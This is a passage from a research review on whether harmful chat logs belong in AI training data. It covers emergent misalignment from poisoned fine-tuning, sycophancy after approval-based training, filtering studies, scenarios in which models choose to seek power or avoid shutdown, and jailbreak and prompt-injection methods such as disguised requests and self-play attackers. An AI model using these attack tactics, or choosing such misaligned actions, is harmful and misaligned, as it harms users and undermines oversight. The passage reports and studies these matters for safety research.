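| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code or wrong health advice | Activity of the toxic persona feature | 5% |
| Parekh | Harmful medical advice | Changes in internal activity | 1% |

The share of bad training data needed to produce misaligned answers depends heavily on the test. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, when 90% of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code, under 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the researchers told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure. The bad behaviour remained but appeared mainly when something in the prompt resembled the bad training examples.

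The cue can be an ordinary topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck. It gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip.

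Later training on good data can have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment with 35 training steps of four correct answers each. But when Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 good examples, the models could still misbehave if a prompt contained cues related to code. A developer who trained on bad replies to abusive users might produce a model that passes ordinary tests and behaves badly only toward abusive users. This is a guess, since none of these experiments involved abusive users, but it would be easy to test.

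Ouyang and colleagues' results are harder to use. They saw a noticeable effect on moral behaviour only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and no effect with code. But they describe the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data as insignificant in one passage and report in another that it increased dangerous and misaligned answers tenfold. They also used standard questions, which would miss any misalignment that depends on a cue.

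#### The CANARY threshold

Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into benign medical training data, at rates from 1% to 20%. The main experiments used a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Harmful answers first appeared at a contamination rate of 7.5%, but comparing the model's internal activity before and after training perfectly distinguished contaminated models from clean ones at 1%. Parekh also tested three other models, and the method was less reliable on one of them, SmolLM2.

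The evidence is too weak to treat 7.5% as a safe limit. Parekh looked for harm with a technique that exaggerates the differences between the original model and the fine-tuned one, and used only 30 prompts. At 7.5% contamination, four of the 30 answers (13.3%) were harmful. Finding no harmful answers among 30 at a lower contamination level is still compatible with a true rate of harmful answers of up to about 10%. In the same paper's experiment on repairing a contaminated model, 70% of answers were harmful before the repair, at just 5% contamination. The paper doesn't reconcile this with the 7.5% threshold. The study also tested medical answers after training on medical advice, so it provides little evidence about whether small amounts of contamination affect answers on other subjects.

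#### Doses in real training data

A typical training mix would contain far less harmful chat than any of these experiments used. WildChat prompts made up a little under 4% of the fine-tuning mix that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3. They replaced the logged replies, but if they had kept them and 1% were harmful, harmful replies would have made up about 0.04% of the mix, or 0.4% if 10% were harmful. The share would be larger for a developer who fine-tuned mainly on chat logs.

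Some examples do much more damage than others, so the share of harmful examples isn't the only thing that matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that models broadly agree on which examples are harmful, but the most influential examples differ between model families and sizes. Removing the worst examples for one model may therefore leave in the worst ones for another. Wang and colleagues also note that deliberate poisoning can work with much smaller fractions than they tested, because an attacker can choose examples for their effect.

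The evidence only partly supports the third premise for accidental contamination. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in many other areas, and even small amounts of bad data can have effects that standard tests miss. But nobody has shown that harmful conversations cause these effects at the rate they occur in ordinary chat logs.

### Damage from approval

Abusive conversations were not needed to make GPT-4o worse in the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI, the update's changes, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

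An abuse filter would not have caught this. A user who likes being flattered and clicks thumbs up has no reason to insult the model, and the flattering reply may contain nothing that a toxicity detector would flag. Removing hostile users could make the problem slightly worse if they are among the people most willing to complain about flattery, though no one has measured that. Developers can address the problem by adjusting how much weight they give to approval and by testing for flattery before release.

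Complaints can be as misleading as praise. Xu and colleagues found that when BlenderBot 3 users marked a reply as inappropriate, crowdworkers judged it good 46% of the time. A developer who removed every conversation with such a complaint would lose many good replies, and one who trained the model against the marked replies would teach it to avoid good ones.

### Abusive messages with good replies

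The main objection to the hygiene argument is that damage comes from imitating bad replies. If a user insults the model and the model answers well, training on that answer should teach it to answer well under pressure. On this view, a developer should check the reply and keep the conversation if the reply is good, however unpleasant the user was.

Vetter and colleagues used loss masking and ordinary questions in their emergent misalignment experiments, and training still damaged the model. Bad replies can therefore cause harm without any abuse from the user. The experiments do not establish that abusive messages are harmless when the reply is good.

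Xu and colleagues also found that BlenderBot 3x improved after training that drew on conversations with many toxic user messages. But they added ordinary conversations, crowdworkers' labels and a method for discouraging bad replies at the same time, so it is impossible to tell what the abusive messages contributed.

Masking may not keep the two halves of a conversation fully separate. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models an unfinished message in which the user says a coin flip will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one. The message stops just before the result. A model that only predicts the next word should give heads and tails about equal probability. Pretrained models mostly did, but after post-training, Qwen 2.5 14B gave an average probability of 83% to the side that led to the harmless task. The figure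 for Llama 3.1 8B was 54%.

Post-training normally teaches a model to produce only its own replies, yet it had changed what these models predicted a user would write. After fine-tuning on dangerous sports advice and risky financial advice, two versions of the Llama model leaned toward the harmful task instead, even though the user messages in their training data were harmless. In one open model whose training stages Nguyen could compare, the preference for the harmless task appeared when the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse chat replies.

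So training on replies can change a model's predictions about users. Nguyen did not test whether hostile user messages, masked and followed by good replies, change how the model itself behaves, which is the effect that matters for the objection. The coin-flip prompts also contained no insults.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train one model on civil requests with good replies and another on abusive versions of the same requests with the same replies, then compare the two models. None of the studies above did this. The comparison should include harmless requests from rude users, because a training set in which every insult precedes a refusal could teach a model to refuse rude people whatever they ask.

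Until someone runs that test, the objection is plausible but unproven. It applies only where the developer masks user messages and doesn't use them as feedback on the replies.

### Abuse and the model's own welfare

If abuse can harm a model, developers may also have a reason to limit its exposure for the model's own sake, whether or not the abuse changes its behaviour.

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat service. The models are to use it only as a last resort in extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, or when a user asks them to end the chat. They are not to use it when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can still start a new chat or edit an earlier message. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but considered this an easy precaution.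 In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks and what Anthropic called apparent distress when real users sought harmful content.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes about 50 automated interviews on each of 17 aspects of the model's situation. The model's answers about abusive users were consistently negative, but they usually favored trying to help such users over leaving. They also favored giving the model a way to end conversations with needlessly abusive users. The answers supported continued red-teaming but suggested that Anthropic check whether it raised welfare concerns.

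It is hard to know how much weight these answers deserve. In 83% of the interviews, the model's answers included a warning that its reports might be unreliable because training had produced them. Anthropic agrees that their reliability is highly uncertain, and adds that a model may repeat phrases from its training data or follow the framing of a question. The answers may deserve more weight than those of earlier models because they were more consistent between interviews and correlated with internal representations of emotion. But those representations also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, and Anthropic doesn't treat them as evidence that the model experiences anything.

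Anthropic does not propose a rule about training data based on these concerns in either the announcement or the system card. The model's suggested remedy for abuse was a way to leave the conversation, which deleting the transcript afterwards would not provide. A welfare argument for excluding transcripts would also need to show that training on a record of abuse can harm a model, and Anthropic does not claim this in either document.

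## Whether removing harmful text works, and what it costs

The last premise of the hygiene argument is that filtering removes the cause of bad behaviour with acceptable drawbacks. Most of the evidence concerns web text in pretraining, and none of the experiments below involved removing users' conversations from post-training data. Filtering web text is common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data before pretraining and doing separate safety training afterwards.

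The results apply only partly to chat logs. A pretraining filter can stop a model from ever seeing a kind of text, but by the time a developer excludes abusive chats from post-training, the model has already read plenty of insults on the web. It should therefore lose less of its understanding of abuse, though it also keeps any bad habits it learned there.

A pretraining filter also removes text that the model would otherwise learn to produce. When user messages are masked, deleting an abusive chat removes only the model's replies as training targets, and many of those replies are good. Some of the web filters below removed more than a third of the corpus, while WildChat prompts were only a small part of Olmo 3's fine-tuning mix. Filtering chat logs would therefore probably damage general ability less than filtering did in these studies.

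### Filtering toxic web pages

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, with three trained on filtered versions of C4. The researchers used the Perspective service to estimate the probability that each page was toxic, and removed pages that scored above a threshold. They then had each model write 25 continuations of each prompt and used Perspective again to measure how often at least one was toxic.

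| Training data | Pages kept | Toxic at least once, no prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Scores above 0.2 removed | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Scores above 0.1 removed | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Scores above 0.05 removed | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output, which supports the hygiene argument. But screening the unfiltered model's output worked better than even the strictest training filter. The researchers generated up to four candidates for each continuation and used a separate classifier to choose one. This lowered the toxicity rate from 87% to 31% for toxic prompts and from 44% to 5% for non-toxic prompts.

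Human raters agreed that filtering made the models less toxic, but they also found that after strong filtering, most of the text that still got a high Perspective score was harmless. Of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Some of the remaining toxicity in the table is therefore harmless text that Perspective misclassified.

The strictest filter made the model worse at predicting text. Its average loss per token rose from 2.30 to 2.47 on the least toxic pages and from 2.62 to 3.52 on the most toxic pages. Overall, the filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model with a third of the parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

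Filtering harmed the model's predictions more for text about some groups than others. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, it raised the loss most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans. It also widened an existing gap in loss between tweets in African-American English and tweets in a dialect closer to that of white Americans. Perspective was more likely to label the African-American English tweets toxic, so filtering probably passed its bias on to the model.

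A chat filter with the same bias would disproportionately delete conversations with people who write in that dialect, even if they had abused no one. The web filter made the model worse at predicting how these people write. If the developer masked user messages, the chat filter would instead deprive the chatbot of examples of how to answer them.

More recent evidence is more favorable to filtering. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tests small models on a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly hurt their performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less. The loss in performance therefore came from having less text, while the benefit came from removing toxicity. Welbl and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text by and about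 different groups, so the two findings are compatible. A filter could make a model less prejudiced against a group and also worse at writing about that group.

### Recognising toxicity

A model that has seen little toxic text may be worse at recognizing it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some of them on versions of C4 filtered at five Perspective thresholds. The more they filtered, the less toxic text the models produced, but the worse the models became at identifying it. The researchers fine-tuned every model on labeled examples before testing it, but this didn't make up for the missing pretraining data.

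They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages. The model trained on the remaining pages identified toxicity best on every test set.

Filtering also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity. The strictest threshold kept 61% of the data and reduced average question-answering performance by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller amount of data may explain this. It can't be the whole explanation, because the inverse filter kept 92% of the data and raised performance by 1.7%, while an ordinary filter that kept 95% lowered it by 0.7%. Toxic text can also be well written. In the Pile, another large corpus, books contained much more profanity and sexual content than average but also scored higher for quality. A model trained without the books produced less toxic text but was worse at identifying toxicity and answering questions.

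A chatbot needs to recognise harmful requests even when they are disguised, such as when a user asks for a scene in a novel but really wants a trick that works. Leaving abusive chats out of post-training would probably not stop it from recognising ordinary insults, because they are common on the web. It might do more to weaken the chatbot's ability to recognise things that appear mainly in chats, such as new jailbreaks.

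### When toxic data makes a model easier to correct

Few people use a model straight after pretraining, so its toxicity at that point matters less than how well later training can reduce it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic pretraining data makes that reduction easier or harder in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus enough text from the forum 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained each version twice, then tried several ways to make the models less toxic.

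The table compares the models trained on clean data with those trained on data that was 10% 4chan text. The scores are Perspective's toxicity ratings, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of prompts from two test sets, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts.

| Method applied after pretraining | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
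|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without correction, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic, which is consistent with the hygiene argument. After every kind of correction, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained on clean data. The largest improvements came from steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes, and from training on pairs of answers.

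Li and colleagues explain this by how models represent concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so some concepts must partly share a direction. The researchers define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is a vector of length one in the concept's direction. Entanglement is 0 if that direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if another concept lies on the same line. If toxicity is highly entangled, pushing the model away from it also disturbs unrelated concepts. In a tiny model with 12 features and only four dimensions, adding more examples of a rare feature made it less entangled. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected toxicity more accurately when the model's training data included 4chan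 text.

Several limits on this result weigh against seeking out toxic data. For most methods, the benefit peaked at around 10% toxic data and then shrank. Supervised fine-tuning gained only roughly two points on each test. Strong steering reduced toxicity the most, but it also made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The 4chan text alone gave no protection against an automated jailbreak, which succeeded 82% of the time with the text and 80% without it. When strong steering was added, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time with the text and 46% without it.

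C4 also has unusually little toxic text to begin with. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.6% of its documents are toxic, compared with 4.3% of the corpus used to train OpenAI's GPT-2. Adding toxic text to C4 may therefore only restore what lighter filtering would have left in.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models refuse harmful requests, which is closer to a chatbot's job. The researchers had AI models rate web pages for harm from 0 to 5, then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of those pages. They gave all the models the same safety training, after which the models almost never complied with harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, a harmless step that tends to weaken safety training, and tested them again.

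| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests after maths training |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful pages rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| Plus the worst pages turned into requests and refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education texts | 20.0% |

Removing the harmful pages made the model slightly worse than leaving them in, and rewriting them made it considerably better. Turning harmful content into a conversation in which the assistant refuses is closest to what a developer could do with abusive chats.

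Some of the same researchers later varied when the rewritten material entered training (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). Models pretrained only on safe text were the least safe before any post-training. The safest models started with safe text and received the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Average scores on general benchmarks were similar, from 35.6% to 37.2%. Every model except those pretrained only on safe text received rewritten material, so the comparison shows that rewriting works better than filtering alone. Only the earlier experiment compared filtering with doing nothing, and the difference was five percentage points.

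### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked much better for keeping specific knowledge out of models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a classifier also reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage of pretraining and cleared nearly half. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

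The filtered models did no better than chance on questions they had to answer without seeing a list of options. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier defences added after pretraining had generally failed within a few hundred.

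However, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. A model with web search could therefore find much of what the filter had removed.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They compared deleting whole documents with removing only the medical tokens within them. For their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computing power to predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model, and over 7,000 times less to match the token-filtered model. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect of filtering grew with model size.

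The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than unfiltered models did. Several studies have found the opposite for toxicity, where models exposed to less toxicity were harder to train to respond properly.

Token filtering could handle the example conversation more precisely. If a classifier could find the two sentences that contain the working trick, the developer could mask them and keep the rest of the transcript. The model would not learn the trick from this chat, but it could still learn it from any web pages in its training data that describe it.

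Filtering knowledge out of training data doesn't always work. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the research and conclude that filters can give lasting protection when they cover an entire field of science or engineering, but not when they target narrower scientific topics or tendencies such as toxicity. They cite a test in which a filter was ineffective on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. They also say it is unclear whether filters can separate harmful knowledge from closely related useful knowledge, as with attacking and defending computer systems. For example, people need much of the same information to protect an email account as to break into one.

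### Good and bad examples of AI behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves worse if its pretraining data describes AI systems behaving badly, and compared removing these bad examples with adding good ones. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. One action was what a well-behaved AI would do, and the other would help the AI gain power, avoid being shut down or get something else for itself.

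A keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and removed most text about AI, along with text about evil machines and other malevolent non-human characters. For two other models, the researchers kept all the original text and added AI-written documents in which an AI faced similar choices, which made up about 1% of the training data. The documents covered only some of the test questions, so the researchers could use the rest to check whether the effect carried over to new situations.

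| Pretraining data | Bad choices, questions covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. The good examples often described an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A model trained only on filtered text would learn little about recognizing or handling such a situation.

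The difference persisted after ordinary safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the original text. Even the model trained on extra bad examples did better than the model trained on the original text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early bad examples may make a behaviour easier to train away later, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. But when Tice and colleagues added bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted through post-training. This is a reason for caution about chat logs, which developers often use even later in training.

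Adding good examples also reduced general ability slightly more than filtering did. Average benchmark scores were 49% with the original text, 48% with filtering and between 45% and 47% with good examples. The researchers had the resources for only one training run for most of these comparisons, and they tested models on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well in a long conversation. Adding good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment.

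### Why the results differ

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. A model needs to have read particular facts to know how to modify a virus. If only a small share of documents contain those facts, removing those documents leaves the model with no way to work the facts out, which is the goal.

Rudeness and willingness to help with a crime are habits that require no special knowledge. A model that can write dialogue can write an insult even if it has seen very few. Removing bad examples weakens the habit, as Welbl and colleagues showed, but doesn't teach the model what to do when someone provokes it. That would explain why rewritten pages, refusals and good examples helped more than filtering in the experiments by Maini and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues.

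A model can't learn to distinguish a threat from a joke, or a real novelist from someone posing as one to harass an ex-partner, without training on examples of both. Filtering removes the harmful examples, so it tends to weaken any safety measure that depends on the model detecting that something is wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as speculation, and nobody has compared all three aims in the same models. But the explanation fits the otherwise puzzling result that removing medical text made refusals easier to teach while removing toxic text made them harder. A model can refuse every question that sounds medical without any medical knowledge, but responding well to abuse requires understanding what the user is doing.

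A single conversation can involve knowledge, habits and recognition. In the example, the working trick is knowledge, the model's replies could teach good or bad habits, and the insults and the novel-scene jailbreak are useful for recognition. Deleting the whole transcript removes all three without considering them separately.

Developers have good reason to keep harmful replies out of the answers a model learns to imitate, especially replies that contain specific dangerous information. Removing these replies should reduce the model's general ability only slightly, because they are a tiny part of the training data. Removing the user's message as well is harder to justify, since the pretraining experiments suggest that harmful material can make a model safer when a developer pairs it with a good response. The evidence therefore doesn't support the broader claim that removing harmful conversations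 makes a model safer with little downside.

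## What real attacks add to refusal training and red-teaming

The case for training on adversarial conversations depends on three claims: real users invent attacks that developers would miss, training on those attacks makes a model harder to break, and no other source of attacks is as good. Research from 2024 supports the first claim and partly supports the second. The third has become much weaker since then, because developers now train AI models to invent attacks.

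### How refusal training works

Refusal training usually has five steps, and the novel-scene jailbreak from the example conversation could go through all of them.

1. **Collect the prompt.** The developer finds the jailbreak in its logs, or gets one from a hired tester or another model. It also removes duplicates.
2. **Write a good reply.** If a model writes the reply, the jailbreak may work on that model too. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a way around this, which is to generate a refusal to the plain request and then attach it to the disguised version. In the example, the model writing the refusal would see only the request about the ex-partner's account.
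3. **Add harmless look-alikes.** These are prompts that resemble attacks but ask for nothing harmful, such as a scene in which a character guesses a password and the text reveals no usable method. Each one comes with a helpful answer.
4. **Train the model.** Supervised fine-tuning needs both the prompts and the written replies, while reinforcement learning needs only the prompts.
5. **Measure two kinds of error.** One is complying with harmful requests. The other is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A model that refused everything would do perfectly on the first measure.

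A model can decline to explain how to break into an account and still help the user write the scene.

### Mining chat logs for tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* is the main test of whether users' attacks are useful. The researchers searched LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat for conversations with a single user message in which OpenAI's moderation system had flagged the message or the reply. They ran the prompts through a small model with light safety training and kept the 16,854 whose answers the classifier Llama Guard labeled harmful.

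The researchers read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics for disguising or justifying a harmful request. GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for the same tactics and for new ones. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped by similarity into 5,688 clusters. The tactics involved style, format, genre and context, and some had not been systematically documented before.

Three public safety datasets had far less variety, with only 66 to 84 clusters each. Much of that gap comes from sample size, because the researchers took only 500 prompts from each dataset. The number of tactics per prompt is a fairer comparison. It was 6.3 in the chat logs and between 1.8 and 2.1 in the safety datasets. That comparison still favours the logs somewhat, since the researchers had selected those prompts for their ability to get past a model's training.

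To test whether the tactics helped to find new attacks, the researchers had a model rewrite plain harmful requests using random combinations of them. They compared the results with PAIR, a method in which a model proposes attacks and revises them after each failure. Against GPT-4, the users' tactics produced a working attack for 79.9% of test requests, and PAIR did so for 78.6%. The gap was wider when the researchers looked for several clearly different attacks on the same request, with success rates of 60.1% and 44.9%, averaged over targets of one to five different attacks in 30 tries. Users' tactics therefore helped mainly by producing a greater variety of attacks, which developers need for training.

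### Training on the mined tactics

The researchers used the tactics to build WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts and replies. It contains 50,050 direct harmful requests, 50,050 harmless requests that resemble them, 82,728 jailbreaks and 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. AI models wrote all the prompts and replies, and only the tactics came from users, so the experiment doesn't test training on raw conversations.

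The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, either alone or with safety data added. The full version added 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each type. In the table, "outside jailbreaks" are human-written templates that other researchers had collected.

| Safety data added | Complied with direct harmful requests | Complied with WildJailbreak test attacks | Complied with outside jailbreaks | Refused harmless look-alikes of jailbreaks |
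|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Existing public safety data | 66.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Direct requests only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks and their look-alikes only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only, direct and jailbreak | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

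Training on all four types made the model much safer with little loss elsewhere. Its refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous rose only from 8.4% to 8.8%. Its score on MT-Bench, the test of short two-part questions, rose from 5.84 to 6.29, and its win rate on an early version of AlpacaEval fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

Leaving out the harmless prompts produced a model that refused more than half of the look-alikes. The researchers combined the two kinds of error in a single score:

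$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - h) + (1 - r)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the share of harmful prompts the model complies with and $r$ is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. On the WildJailbreak tests, the model trained only on harmful prompts had an $h$ of 0.2% and an $r$ of 54.4%, which gives a score of 72.7%. The model with no safety data scored 64.1%, and the model with all four types scored 98.4%. A developer that collects attacks from its logs and trains on refusals alone could therefore produce a model only modestly better overall than one with no safety data.

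Disguised prompts clearly mattered, since a model that had learned to refuse direct requests still complied with most jailbreaks. But the fall from 71.0% to 1.7% overstates the benefit, because the researchers built the test attacks with the same method as the training data. The fall from 66.0% to 14.0% on outside jailbreaks is better evidence, though such templates circulate widely online and some may have been in the chat logs.

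The experiment also doesn't show that the disguises have to come from users. Showing that would require a comparison with an equally large dataset built from tactics a model invented. The existing public safety data did much worse, but the researchers suspect a problem with its replies. The data consists of pairs of answers, and the better answer may still be a poor one to imitate.

The number of attacks in raw logs was another limit. Adding 2,000 safety examples produced a clear improvement, but a combined score above 95% required up to 60,000, more than three times the number of attacks the researchers had found in the two collections.

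### Fixed collections and attackers who adapt

Any collection of past attacks is fixed, while real attackers change their approach when it fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

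Three of the 12 defenses worked by training a model on examples of attacks. One had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% under an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks broke the other two in every case tested. The training examples for all three came from programs, not users, but the paper's explanation also applies to chat logs. A model can learn to resist the attacks in a fixed set without learning to resist new ones. Nasr and colleagues argue from earlier work on image classifiers that meaningful robustness requires generating new attacks against the model while it trains.

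This weakens the case for storing large numbers of old jailbreaks as training material. They still have some use, because many attackers paste in a prompt they found online, and a model that resists known jailbreaks will stop those people.

### Automated attackers

OpenAI has tried training models against new attacks on a very large scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a model built to attack other models. They argue that human testers, prompted models and real traffic supply too few attacks, so models trained on them quickly overfit to their patterns.

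GPT-Red mainly practises prompt injection. In the indirect form, an attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. In the direct form, a user writes a message meant to override the developer's instructions, so the conversation counts as adversarial in this report.

GPT-Red trains by self-play against a defending model. In each round, the system picks a task for the defender and a place where an outsider could plant text. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, receives its responses and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that alters something an outsider couldn't reach. GPT-Red is rewarded if the attack works, and the defender is rewarded for resisting it and completing the task. Both models then update, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as the old ones stop working.

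*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its attack system, reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people who had taken part in an earlier attack competition. An early version found a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, that class worked less than 10% of the time on the new model. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no sign that the model was simply refusing more. So developers no longer depend on users for new attacks, at least for prompt injection.

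GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a dataset that people had written for the competition. The dataset is fixed, so this result is weak evidence about how GPT-5.6 would handle people who could adapt their attacks. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios, less than 4% succeeded, but GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red.

These results are less informative about refusal training. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has practiced less with jailbreaks for harmful content and with attacks that build up over several messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more direct evidence. OpenAI tested this later model, released in September 2026, with jailbreaks written by attacker models, half of them from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra refused at high rates, and it did better than earlier models against attackers that could adapt over several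 turns and differed considerably from those used in training. On jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models.

Nobody has measured how much real attacks would still add to a model trained with self-play. Wallace and colleagues compared self-play with weaker automated attackers, not with attacks from users. For jailbreak training, their method rejects attacks that don't look like plausible user conversations, and a developer needs to know what real conversations look like to set that standard well.

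### Testers, competitions and bug reports

People still find attacks that automated methods miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's 13% for people, but the two studies counted success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a success for people if any participant found a working attack, whereas Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates. GPT-Red is also a newer and much more heavily trained attacker, but its developers say that people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare attack success rates, likewise treats manual red-teaming as critical for finding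 new kinds of attack.

Developers can also collect attacks from people other than ordinary users by hiring testers, running competitions or offering bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) treats these methods as complementary. Bounties reveal jailbreaks that work on deployed systems, competitions show how tactics spread among participants, and organised red-teaming tests many models and configurations systematically. A bounty report usually explains how the attack works, and the person who sends it has agreed to share it.

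But someone who wants to keep using a jailbreak has no reason to report it, so the developer may find it only in its own logs. This is the best remaining argument for examining real attacks, but the developer needs relatively few of them. Once it has found one new attack, a model can produce thousands of variants, much as WildTeaming did with users' tactics.

OpenAI's practice suggests that automated search doesn't find every jailbreak. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes spending more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The company still planned to reproduce, fix and retest jailbreaks that people reported after release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra adds that the company tests new models on jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure that old weaknesses haven't returned.

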